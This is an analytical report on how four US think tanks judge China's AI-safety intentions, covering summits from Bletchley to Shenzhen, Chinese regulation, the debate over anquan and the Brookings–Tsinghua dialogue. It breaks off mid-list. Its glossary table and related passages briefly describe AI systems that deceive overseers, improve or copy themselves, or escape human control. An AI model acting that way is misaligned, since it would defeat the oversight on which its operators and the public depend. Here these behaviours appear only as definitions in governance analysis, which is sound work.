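# How Carnegie, Brookings, CSET and RAND judge China's intentions on AI safety

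## What China has agreed to so far, and what the analysts are trying to judge

The United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Either country could act alone to test its models more carefully, slow their development or keep them out of weapons, but each government fears that the other would use the time to get ahead. An agreement might ease that fear. Whether one is possible depends partly on what the Chinese government thinks about the risks, which is hard for outsiders to establish because Chinese leaders deliberate in private and officials speak in set phrases. Their statements can also be ambiguous because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". A sentence about AI *anquan* may concern a model that escapes its operators' control, foreign hackers or threats to political stability.

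Four American research institutions have tried to judge China's intentions on AI safety. At the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, Matt Sheehan and colleagues work mainly from Chinese policy documents and conversations with people who shape them. The Brookings Institution, a public-policy research organisation also in Washington, draws on its unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, collects and translates Chinese-language material, much of it technical or military. RAND, a nonprofit that does much of its research for the US government, relies more on the history of arms control and on technical analysis of what one country could check about another.

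### Five questions

People often ask whether China is "serious" about AI safety. That runs together at least five questions, and the answers need not match:

- Are Chinese leaders worried about the risks of advanced AI?
- Will they talk to the United States about those risks?
- Will they make a political commitment, that is, a public undertaking that creates no legal obligation, such as a summit statement?
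- Will they accept a binding commitment, one that a state regards as obligatory and normally enters into by treaty or other formal agreement?
- If they accepted one, would they comply?

A government can worry about AI and still refuse to talk if it suspects the talks are meant to hold it back. It can also talk without being very worried, because taking part brings recognition as an equal and a chance to complain about export controls. Political commitments are easy to make and to drop. Even a treaty doesn't guarantee compliance, which is why much of the research concerns verification, or how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Good verification would let the United States sign without first deciding how far it trusts the Chinese government.

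The weight of evidence from meetings also depends on whether the talks are official. Officials speak for their governments in Track 1 dialogues, while Track 2 dialogues, such as the one between Brookings and Tsinghua, bring together experts and former officials who speak unofficially and whose governments can disown what they say. Track 2 talks may reveal a good deal about what worries well-connected people in Beijing, but they cannot commit China to anything. Everything in the record below comes from governments.

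### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima, 2023 to 2024

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. They recognised that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They resolved to work together on identifying the risks, but left each country to write its own policies. The declaration was a political commitment that put no limit on any model, and its terms were so loose that it would be hard to name an act that clearly breached them.

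US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first Track 1 dialogue on AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from the summer of 2026, a senior director of the National Security Council and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, rather than its arms-control department, led the Chinese side. The meeting ended without a joint statement, so it created no commitments. The dialogue did not outlast the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, because the generalist diplomats who ran the talks had neither the technical capacity to assess frontier models nor authority over them.

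The third item is narrower and firmer. Meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, which makes it a political commitment by each. Neither signed a treaty on it or offered a way to verify it, and it is not obvious how a foreign inspector could confirm that another country's chain of nuclear command contains no software. The commitment was probably easy for both leaders to make, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. Still, in mid-2026 Asia Society described it as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

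### Beijing and Washington, May to September 2026

Shortly before President Donald Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) backed the decision to put AI on the meeting's agenda. It argued that recent American models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon do the same. It also called scepticism about official talks "appropriate".

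Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun formally announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI, while Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confirmed it only informally, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans spoke of "standard guardrails", but The Next Web pointed out that the two governments had not agreed on the record what these would cover, and that the round had produced no schedule, working group or signed text. The two governments' accounts of the summit also differed beyond AI. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations concluded that the Americans had come away promoting deals and the Chinese promoting a doctrine, and that they used the word "stability" to mean different things.

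Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the first exchange four months later, during a round of trade talks in New York, according to the Chinese state broadcaster's report *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (CCTV News). China's commerce ministry called it the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, because the Geneva meeting came earlier. Asia Society had suggested that each government's choice of who would handle the dialogue would show how it understood the problem. Both chose their trade negotiators. They may have done so simply because Bessent and He already had a working relationship, but neither man's ministry is an obvious place to find expertise on AI models.

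Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, from 23 to 25 September, and produced the most solid agreement so far. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as reported by Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported nearly the same terms in *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), with the next round in November. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua continued to call it AI.

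Both governments have publicly made a political commitment, in nearly the same words, to this incident channel, a direct line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The commitment has little detail so far. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump and Xi also showed no interest in anything more restrictive. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, recorded that both had rebuffed calls from some people in the American technology industry for pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development.

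The two sides then described the November round rather differently. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social-media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations, who explained that time had been short in September and that the specifics would have to wait for November. The commentary set out an ambitious list:

- common standards for classifying and grading risks, including a shared idea of what counts as a "major" one
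- rules on which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and with what information
- some consequence for a country that fails to report
- a fuller part in the discussion for China and for other countries

The third item would move the incident channel partway from a political commitment towards a binding one. Bessent's preview was milder. In a New York speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He mentioned the channel, but no penalty for leaving it unused. The commentary from a state-media account suggests that someone close to the talks has thought about obligations, and that the idea was acceptable enough to publish. But it is not a negotiating position,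 and the Chinese government could easily drop the idea.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, for about an hour, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US government had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. One consultant quoted by Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought it would be much simpler to show results on farm trade than on AI.

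The official Chinese account in English, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The Chinese text uses *anquan* for "safety", so "security risks" would be an equally faithful translation. The part about human control is less ambiguous, and is notable coming from a Chinese leader speaking to an American president, but it doesn't commit China to any action.

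A fuller Chinese-language account by Xinhua reporters Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, adds that Trump named "superintelligence", along with farm products and energy, as a field for closer cooperation. It attributes the term only to Trump. Both accounts mention an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations in general, but neither says that the plan will cover AI. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what these were, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so the quoted wording may not be exact.

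A day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions of the agreement, one covering "any" military decision and the other only "major" military actions or operations. The difference is large because the second version leaves out most of the targeting, surveillance and cyber work for which armed forces want AI.

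Neither of the two Xinhua accounts mentions military decisions, and no other Chinese statement appears to confirm what Bessent said. In Lima, by contrast, both governments published the sentence about nuclear weapons. Xi may well have agreed in conversation, and his public line about human control is compatible with that. But a political commitment has to be made publicly, and the Chinese government does not seem to have made one on this point. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* more than a week after the meeting.

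### Binding terms, verification and the missing round

Nothing on this list is binding or provides for verification. The reporting rules that Yuyuan Tantian described come closest, but the two governments have not yet adopted them.

This does not show that China has refused a binding agreement on AI, since there is no public sign that the United States has offered one, and Trump has not sounded likely to. When he agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as The Straits Times recalled. This diplomacy also generally produces light commitments. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint "peace declaration" in which they pledged to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable. Putin said that it would not force any country to comply,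 according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On this record, the answer to the second question is yes and the answer to the third is a qualified yes, but there has been no real test of the fourth.

Asia Society argued that neither government has an institution with both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, has the skill, but it works through voluntary arrangements with companies and cannot stop a release. In China, responsibility is spread over several ministries, the security services and the armed forces, and no agency has a clear mandate to judge frontier risks. Either government could therefore sign an agreement in good faith and still not know whether its own companies were complying. For this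 reason, Asia Society expected one or two years of work towards a patchwork of technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures, starting with cyberattacks and biological misuse, rather than a single treaty.

Even the talks appear to be behind schedule. Both governments had announced a round of the dialogue for November 2026, but by early December neither appeared to have reported holding one. They may consider the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen a substitute for that round, or they may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

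## Carnegie: growing concern in Beijing, but no binding agreement soon

Matt Sheehan, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative, pays less attention to summits than to how China regulates AI at home, where debates among scholars, companies and officials leave a written record. He and his colleagues think that concern about catastrophic risks has grown a good deal in Chinese policy circles since 2021, but that a binding agreement with the United States is unlikely for now.

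### How Sheehan traces a regulation

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) calls his method reverse engineering. He starts with a finished regulation, breaks it down into its terms and requirements, and traces each one back to whoever first proposed it. From this he builds a four-layer model of Chinese policymaking, which he calls a "policy funnel". The layers are a real-world problem, the worldview of Xi and the Communist Party, a debate among scholars, companies and journalists, and drafting by party and state bodies. Ideas often move back and forth between the layers.

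China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what people see online, went through all four. In 2017 the party turned against the apps of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, because their personalised feeds weakened its control over what people read. As the policy debate widened, academics and journalists drew attention to delivery workers whose schedules depended on an algorithm, and the drafters added protections for them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led the drafting and brought in other ministries as co-signatories.

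Sheehan found little sign that Xi had managed this process in detail. Xi sets the direction, and no official will contradict his stated wishes. But state media did not credit him with directing the AI rules, and Sheehan traced many provisions to think tanks or academics. Because scientists and policy advisers may supply much of the content of regulation, Sheehan treats their current worries as early evidence of what ministries may regulate in a few years. Chinese academics also staff the government's advisory bodies, while Chinese technology executives have less say in public debate than American ones.

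### Signs of concern, 2021 to 2025

In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) applied this approach to catastrophic risk. In 2021 Wen Gao, a laboratory director who had led a Politburo study session on AI, warned with his co-authors that a self-improving AI would cause catastrophe unless people developed countermeasures. In October 2023 Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that raised the possibility of human extinction. They asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

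Such worries can move from expert advisers to China's top leadership, as one phrase shows. In September 2021 an expert committee at the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan, called for AI to always remain under human control. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words in October 2023, and Xi repeated them to Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026. He did not improvise them for that meeting, but by then they were also a stock phrase that officials can repeat without having decided anything.

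Sheehan focused most on a July 2024 clause in which the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for five years, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. He interpreted the ambiguous word from its context. The clause appears in a passage on public security, near food and drug safety and biosecurity, while the document covers AI-generated content elsewhere. He concluded that the party had large-scale threats to public safety in mind.

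The follow-up documents were less clear. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, but not frontier risks. An article in the *People's Daily* called for research on "frontier safety technology". Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, later identified the article's author as an official in Jiangsu province, so the article is weaker evidence of what the leadership meant.

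Chinese companies have also made promises. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025), Sheehan's colleague and co-director, found these very similar to the commitments that mostly Western companies had made at a summit in Seoul that May. Both groups promised red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and more openness about what their models can do. But the Seoul signatories also promised to define unacceptable risks and to say what they would do if a model reached them. The Chinese text lacks these red lines, perhaps because the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. The omission is large because red lines are the part of such a promise that could stop a release.

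Singer still took the pledge seriously because an industry consortium under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had organised it. An earlier pledge from the same consortium had helped lead to binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

In February 2025 a group of prominent experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Singer and colleagues studied it through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. They thought the experts behind it, including Yao, Xue and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, were genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. They were less sure that the government was, and thought it had backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. CnAISDA appeared to have no staff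 or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. Its website seemed to be only in English, and its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety".

### Growth, control and Framework 2.0

In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and Sheehan described a cycle in Chinese policy, in which leaders loosen the rules to promote growth when they feel that China is behind in technology and reassert control when they feel strong. After a permissive period from 2017, leaders cracked down on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022. They were confident in Chinese AI at the time, and the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021. They eased off after ChatGPT appeared and growth fell to 3.1%. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored their confidence in Chinese technology, but the economy stayed weak. Leaders had not faced this combination before,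 and Singer and Sheehan did not predict whether Beijing would tighten control or keep the rules loose.

The crackdown mostly concerned information and the party's authority over companies, so another period of tight control would not necessarily bring stricter tests of frontier AI for catastrophic risks.

Two bodies under the CAC published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. It covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, picked out what the drafters had added or expanded since the first version a year earlier:

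- open-source models, which could make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones
- falling demand for human labour
- help for terrorists seeking nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, with a recommendation to keep sensitive material out of training data
- loss of human control, with "circuit breakers" as a suggested remedy for extreme situations

The framework is non-binding guidance, but Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn it into binding technical standards faster than the United States would with a similar document. The first version had already led to standards for labelling AI-generated content, some of which were in force within a year. Ten days after publishing the second version, one of the two bodies invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Grading also appears in the state-linked commentary on what China wanted from the November 2026 talks,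 so China may be trying to extend a domestic project abroad.

Sheehan and Singer judged that the document was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, and therefore more likely to reflect real thinking. For the same reason, they did not see it as preparation for any particular international agreement. The drafters did issue an English translation and mention international cooperation, which suggests a diplomatic purpose. But they launched the document at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting where China presented a different AI initiative.

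Sheehan asked some of the people involved what the new passages on safety meant. They told him that safety was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it, he recalled in a May 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* He also said that Chinese companies' testing for frontier risks was nowhere near that of their American rivals.

### The dispute over *anquan*

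Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, thinks this kind of reading overstates convergence, and in July 2025 he named both Sheehan and Singer. His main evidence was a set of CAC standards released that March, under which developers should guard against 31 risks and test their models with at least 2,000 questions. Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list of risks. In a set of sample questions, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power.

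Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the December 2024 pledge had contributed to these standards. Colville inferred that they understood *anquan* in the pledge the same way, with the party's political security first. He also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two gave stock statements about the government's work to preserve minority cultures, and the third suggested some programmes but steered him towards official ones.

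Colville is right about the rules that bind Chinese companies. They cannot legally launch a model without meeting the CAC's standards, and Sheehan and Singer themselves described control of political content as the core driver of binding regulation so far. But Chinese experts don't necessarily mean censorship when they discuss catastrophic risk. Framework 2.0, which came out two months after Colville's article, treats weapons and loss of human control separately from content. China has written political control into law, but it has addressed catastrophic risk mostly through guidance. An American negotiator would be wise to name the risk in any agreement, because *anquan* covers both meanings and a general promise on AI *anquan* could let China count censorship as compliance.

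The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, draws more hopeful conclusions from similar evidence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by leaders, diplomats and scientists. The most striking is from Xi, who told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also called for monitoring, early-warning and emergency-response systems. The Politburo had used similar language after a study session in April 2025, so top leaders have voiced this concern for more than a year.

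This is good evidence that Chinese leaders are willing to talk about loss of control, and fair evidence that they worry about it. It is much weaker evidence of support for binding limits. Most of the officials quoted were calling for global governance in general terms, often under the United Nations, and none offered to restrict a Chinese model. MIRI also places Xi's words alongside those of Zeng Yi, a scientist who has signed a call to pause large AI experiments, without asking how much influence Zeng has. Carnegie's researchers cite many of the same people, but they also look at budgets, legal force and which ministry is in charge, so their conclusions are more cautious.

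### How China received the calls for pacing

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) described an argument he often hears in AI safety discussions, that America must slow frontier development but can't unless China does, and China won't. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) examined the claim that China won't in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require a deliberate slowdown. Chinese media gave them some coverage, but the Chinese government made no official statement. China's response changed after 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Amodei argued that America's lead over authoritarian governments, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party, limited how far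 it could slow down. To protect that lead, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports and action against Chinese "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering". In an editorial, the state-backed *Global Times* accused Amodei of following a Cold War script, as The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) also reported. It and *China Daily* read the essay as a plan to first hold Chinese companies back and then write the world's safety rules without China. They also accused American companies of using China as an excuse for heavy spending and for regulation that would shut out smaller rivals. Chinese experts quoted in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) saw the same wish to contain China on both sides of the American debate.

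Sheehan and Zhuang pointed out that nearly all of this was about how Amodei discussed China, and very little was about pacing itself. They argued that a proposal combined with an attack on the party will always draw a reply to the attack. Earlier calls for a slowdown had provoked no official anger over the summer, which supports their argument. This evidence is not conclusive, because those calls had also attracted less attention and silence does not necessarily mean agreement.

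Beyond the official response, Sheehan and Zhuang found that much of the technology and business press had covered the debate fairly factually. Many sceptics doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. In private conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and were interested in pacing as one possible response. Sheehan and Zhuang added that the wider community was in no way embracing the idea. Outsiders can't check these conversations, and people who talk to American researchers may be more sympathetic to pacing than those who don't.

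A blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu fits their description. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates part of it. Liu expected AI to overtake his skills within a year and felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would carry on without him. He also distrusted Anthropic and did not want it to control the most advanced AI. Someone with these views might welcome a slowdown that covered everyone but oppose Amodei's version.

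Other evidence is less encouraging. Kanchwala, in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, reported in December 2026 that Chinese AI experts had rejected the appeals and wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures. Opinion is mixed even on the value of the technology. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, found a growing number of Chinese commentators and scientists who worried about hype, lost jobs and safety. Sheehan and Zhuang's distinction between scepticism and rejection seems sound for experts, but the government's public answer is still no.

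Leicht and Singer (2026) discussed the official response in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, three days after Amodei's essay appeared. Singer thought the response probably reflected geopolitics more than a permanent position, and that China might reconsider once its companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan thinks neither country should wait for a treaty. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposed "AI safety in parallel", under which each country reduces the risks from its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, while the two exchange information. He would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

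Sheehan thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible now because each country regards AI as critical to a contest for supremacy and neither trusts the other. Even the leading scientists don't know how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful, so he thinks it matters more that both countries get better at safety than that they do the same things. Negotiators would presumably also struggle to write lasting obligations while the best methods are still unknown.

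In the exchange, the United States could share ways of testing whether a model can design a new pathogen or deliberately escape human control. China could explain how it registers and tests models, and how it writes technical standards with companies and academics. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from these processes, though he does not want it to copy rules that restrict speech. Official talks would cover the sensitive subjects, and Track 2 dialogues could cover the rest.

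Some of this is delicate because learning to test for a dangerous ability can help someone build it. Sheehan would weigh how much a technique improves safety against how much it adds to capability. In his view, a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Where the details were too risky to share, officials could discuss general approaches. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would also forbid both sides to reveal specialist knowledge in fields such as biology, or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from models.

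The talks would not require the Americans to believe Chinese officials who said they took a risk "very seriously". A few hours of detailed questions would often show whether the Chinese side had thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. Sheehan therefore hopes to build confidence in the other side's understanding of the technology, and he makes no claim about its intentions. He accepts that a government can understand a danger and still do nothing, so he would combine what the talks revealed with an analysis of its interests. This limit is sensible, but it leaves much of the fear behind the race in place, because an American official might be certain after the talks that the Chinese understood the risks and still expect them to press ahead.

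Sheehan also rules out a deal in which China promises more caution on AI safety in return for looser American export controls on chips. He argues that safety problems keep changing, and that a government that worked on them only as a concession would do so half-heartedly. He would walk away if such a deal were all the Chinese side wanted. Singer agrees, and partly blames this issue for the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks, where the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted the controls lifted. The objection is strongest for work that needs real commitment, such as research, and weaker for promises the other side could check, because a reluctant country can still keep them.

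In the May interview with ChinaTalk, Sheehan had very low hopes for a grand bargain in which the two countries would set up a hotline and call each other as soon as something went wrong. By September they had agreed on the incident channel, which goes slightly further than he expected. It is still unknown whether either country would use it promptly.

### From experts to leaders

Sheehan's method starts with rules that the government adopted, so it is biased towards experts whose ideas succeeded and may miss those whose ideas failed. In 2023, Sheehan and the Chinese scholars he followed expected China to work towards a comprehensive national AI law, but by July 2025 he and Singer reported that China had delayed it. Similarly, advocates of a Chinese AI safety institute got CnAISDA, which has influential members but little capacity.

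Experts have changed policy. In April 2023 the CAC proposed making companies guarantee that the data used to train chatbots was true and accurate, which was practically impossible. Scholars objected publicly, companies lobbied quietly, and the final rules that July were much softer. But youth unemployment had reached 21.3% in June and the leadership badly wanted growth, so what the experts asked for suited it. Experts who want to restrain frontier AI would be asking leaders to accept economic losses and possibly a strategic disadvantage.

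A binding agreement with the United States would also involve different people. Sheehan's evidence comes mainly from domestic rules that Xi left to regulators and their advisers. Xi can dictate the outcome on subjects he follows closely, such as the Zero COVID policy, and relations with Washington are surely one of them. The views of Yao or Xue are therefore a reasonable guide to what Chinese regulators may ask of Chinese companies in a few years, but a much poorer guide to what Xi would sign.

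## Brookings and Tsinghua: seven years of unofficial talks

The advisers Sheehan follows help write China's rules for its own companies, but they have much less say over its military or its dealings with Washington. The Brookings Institution's Track 2 dialogue with Tsinghua University involves some people who are closer to the military and to US-China relations. Since October 2019, American and Chinese experts, including former officials and retired officers, have met to discuss AI in national security, mainly in weapons and military command.

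### How the talks work

The idea for the talks came from a session on AI at a forum Tsinghua hosted in July 2019. Brookings then approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, who chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, gave this account at a public Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). According to Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, Fu led the Chinese team at first, and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American one. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy, later took over the American side. The Berggruen Institute and Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation paid for the talks.

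The first round took place in Beijing. After that, the teams met in third countries (at least three times in Munich) or, during the pandemic, online. In June 2026, Xiao, Sun and colleagues counted 14 rounds (*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). According to Xiao and Zhu (*Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, 2024), both think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments.

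Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, recalled at the webinar that each side circulated memos before the early rounds, including some on how AI systems fail. He thought these had weakened one argument for rushing military AI into service, that caution was pointless because the other country didn't understand the dangers. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon did something nobody intended, but she didn't specify whose weapon it was. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side.

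Policy documents record what a government has settled on, while exercises like these can show how well-connected people reason when no prepared statement fits, and which fears they raise themselves. Schneider found that differences between the teams' proposed scenarios showed where each team saw the greatest danger. But this evidence reaches the public mostly through participants, who naturally want the talks to look useful. They also have reasons to hold back. *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, warned that Track 2 talks can disclose capabilities that governments want to keep secret.

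The talks also cannot show what the Chinese military is building. When a journalist asked how the two countries' military uses of AI compared, Schneider replied that nobody in the dialogue could speak for either military. Schneider added that the United States had published policies on the subject, while the group was still waiting for similar ones from China.

The webinar brought out one difference that bears on frontier AI. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, had noticed that the Chinese team was more sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in every area. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on that team, did not believe that current methods would lead to it. Xiao replied that Chinese scientists disagreed fiercely about this. A government that doesn't expect AGI has little reason to accept limits on building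 it. Opinion may have changed since the webinar, which took place in January 2025. In September 2026, Xiao noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that DeepSeek's chief executive and a co-founder of Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had both discussed AGI publicly.

### Same words, different meanings

The teams found early on that they used the same terms to mean different things. In August 2024 they published parallel glossaries, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms*. Xiao and Zhu had reported a "consensus on 25 terms" that April, but this probably meant that the teams had agreed on which terms to define, since Hass and Kahl explained in the same month that the teams were comparing their countries' definitions, not looking for shared ones.

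Later additions covered the risks of advanced AI. At the twelfth round, in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms related to these risks and each defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Chinese definition of "loss of control" followed in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

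| Term | American team | Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator can override it | "Unacceptable" if it is lethal, free of human control for the whole mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond human prediction; "acceptable" if it always remains under human control |
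| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have proper training on a weapon designed and tested for control | People confirm at critical points, such as verifying the target and before the strike |
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee a system, including because it deceives them, improves itself or copies itself | A system fails to follow the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

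The most serious gap is over autonomous weapons. The Chinese team took its list of five features from a paper that the Chinese government submitted to United Nations talks in 2022. A weapon apparently needs all five to count as unacceptable, so a drone that chose and killed its own targets would not count if it had an off switch. A treaty that banned only "unacceptable" weapons would therefore ban very little that an army might want. The American definition covers far more weapons but does not prohibit them, and Pentagon policy allows them, with senior officials reviewing some first.

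The Chinese definition of meaningful human control is stricter than the American one in one respect. It requires a person to confirm before the strike, while the American wording seems to let a well-informed operator launch a weapon that finds its target later. However, Tsinghua CISS pointed out that this was a scholars' concept, not an official military term in China.

An ordinary malfunction might count as loss of control under the first half of the Chinese definition, so the two governments could easily disagree about which incidents to report through the new incident channel.

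### The limits they proposed

*Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) described the first three rounds, which the teams had kept confidential until then. Both sides agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, especially the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep force proportionate. They also agreed that these weapons should operate under "appropriate" human oversight or control. The Chinese side suggested grading weapons on a five-level scale, from semi-automated to fully automated. In April 2024, Hass and Kahl's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published by Brookings, repeated both points of agreement and added that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

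*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a later paper by four participants, is more specific. In it, Sisson suggested three ways to decide which military AI dangers the countries should tackle first: by their probability and severity, by the number of foreseeable scenarios, or by how soon the technology will be ready for use. There is no accepted method for estimating the probabilities. Kahl, Xiao and Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, replied separately, so the paper contains no joint list of limits.

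Kahl's list was the most concrete. It included:

- human authorisation for any use of weapons when the two forces meet in peacetime, for example when one country's aircraft intercept another's
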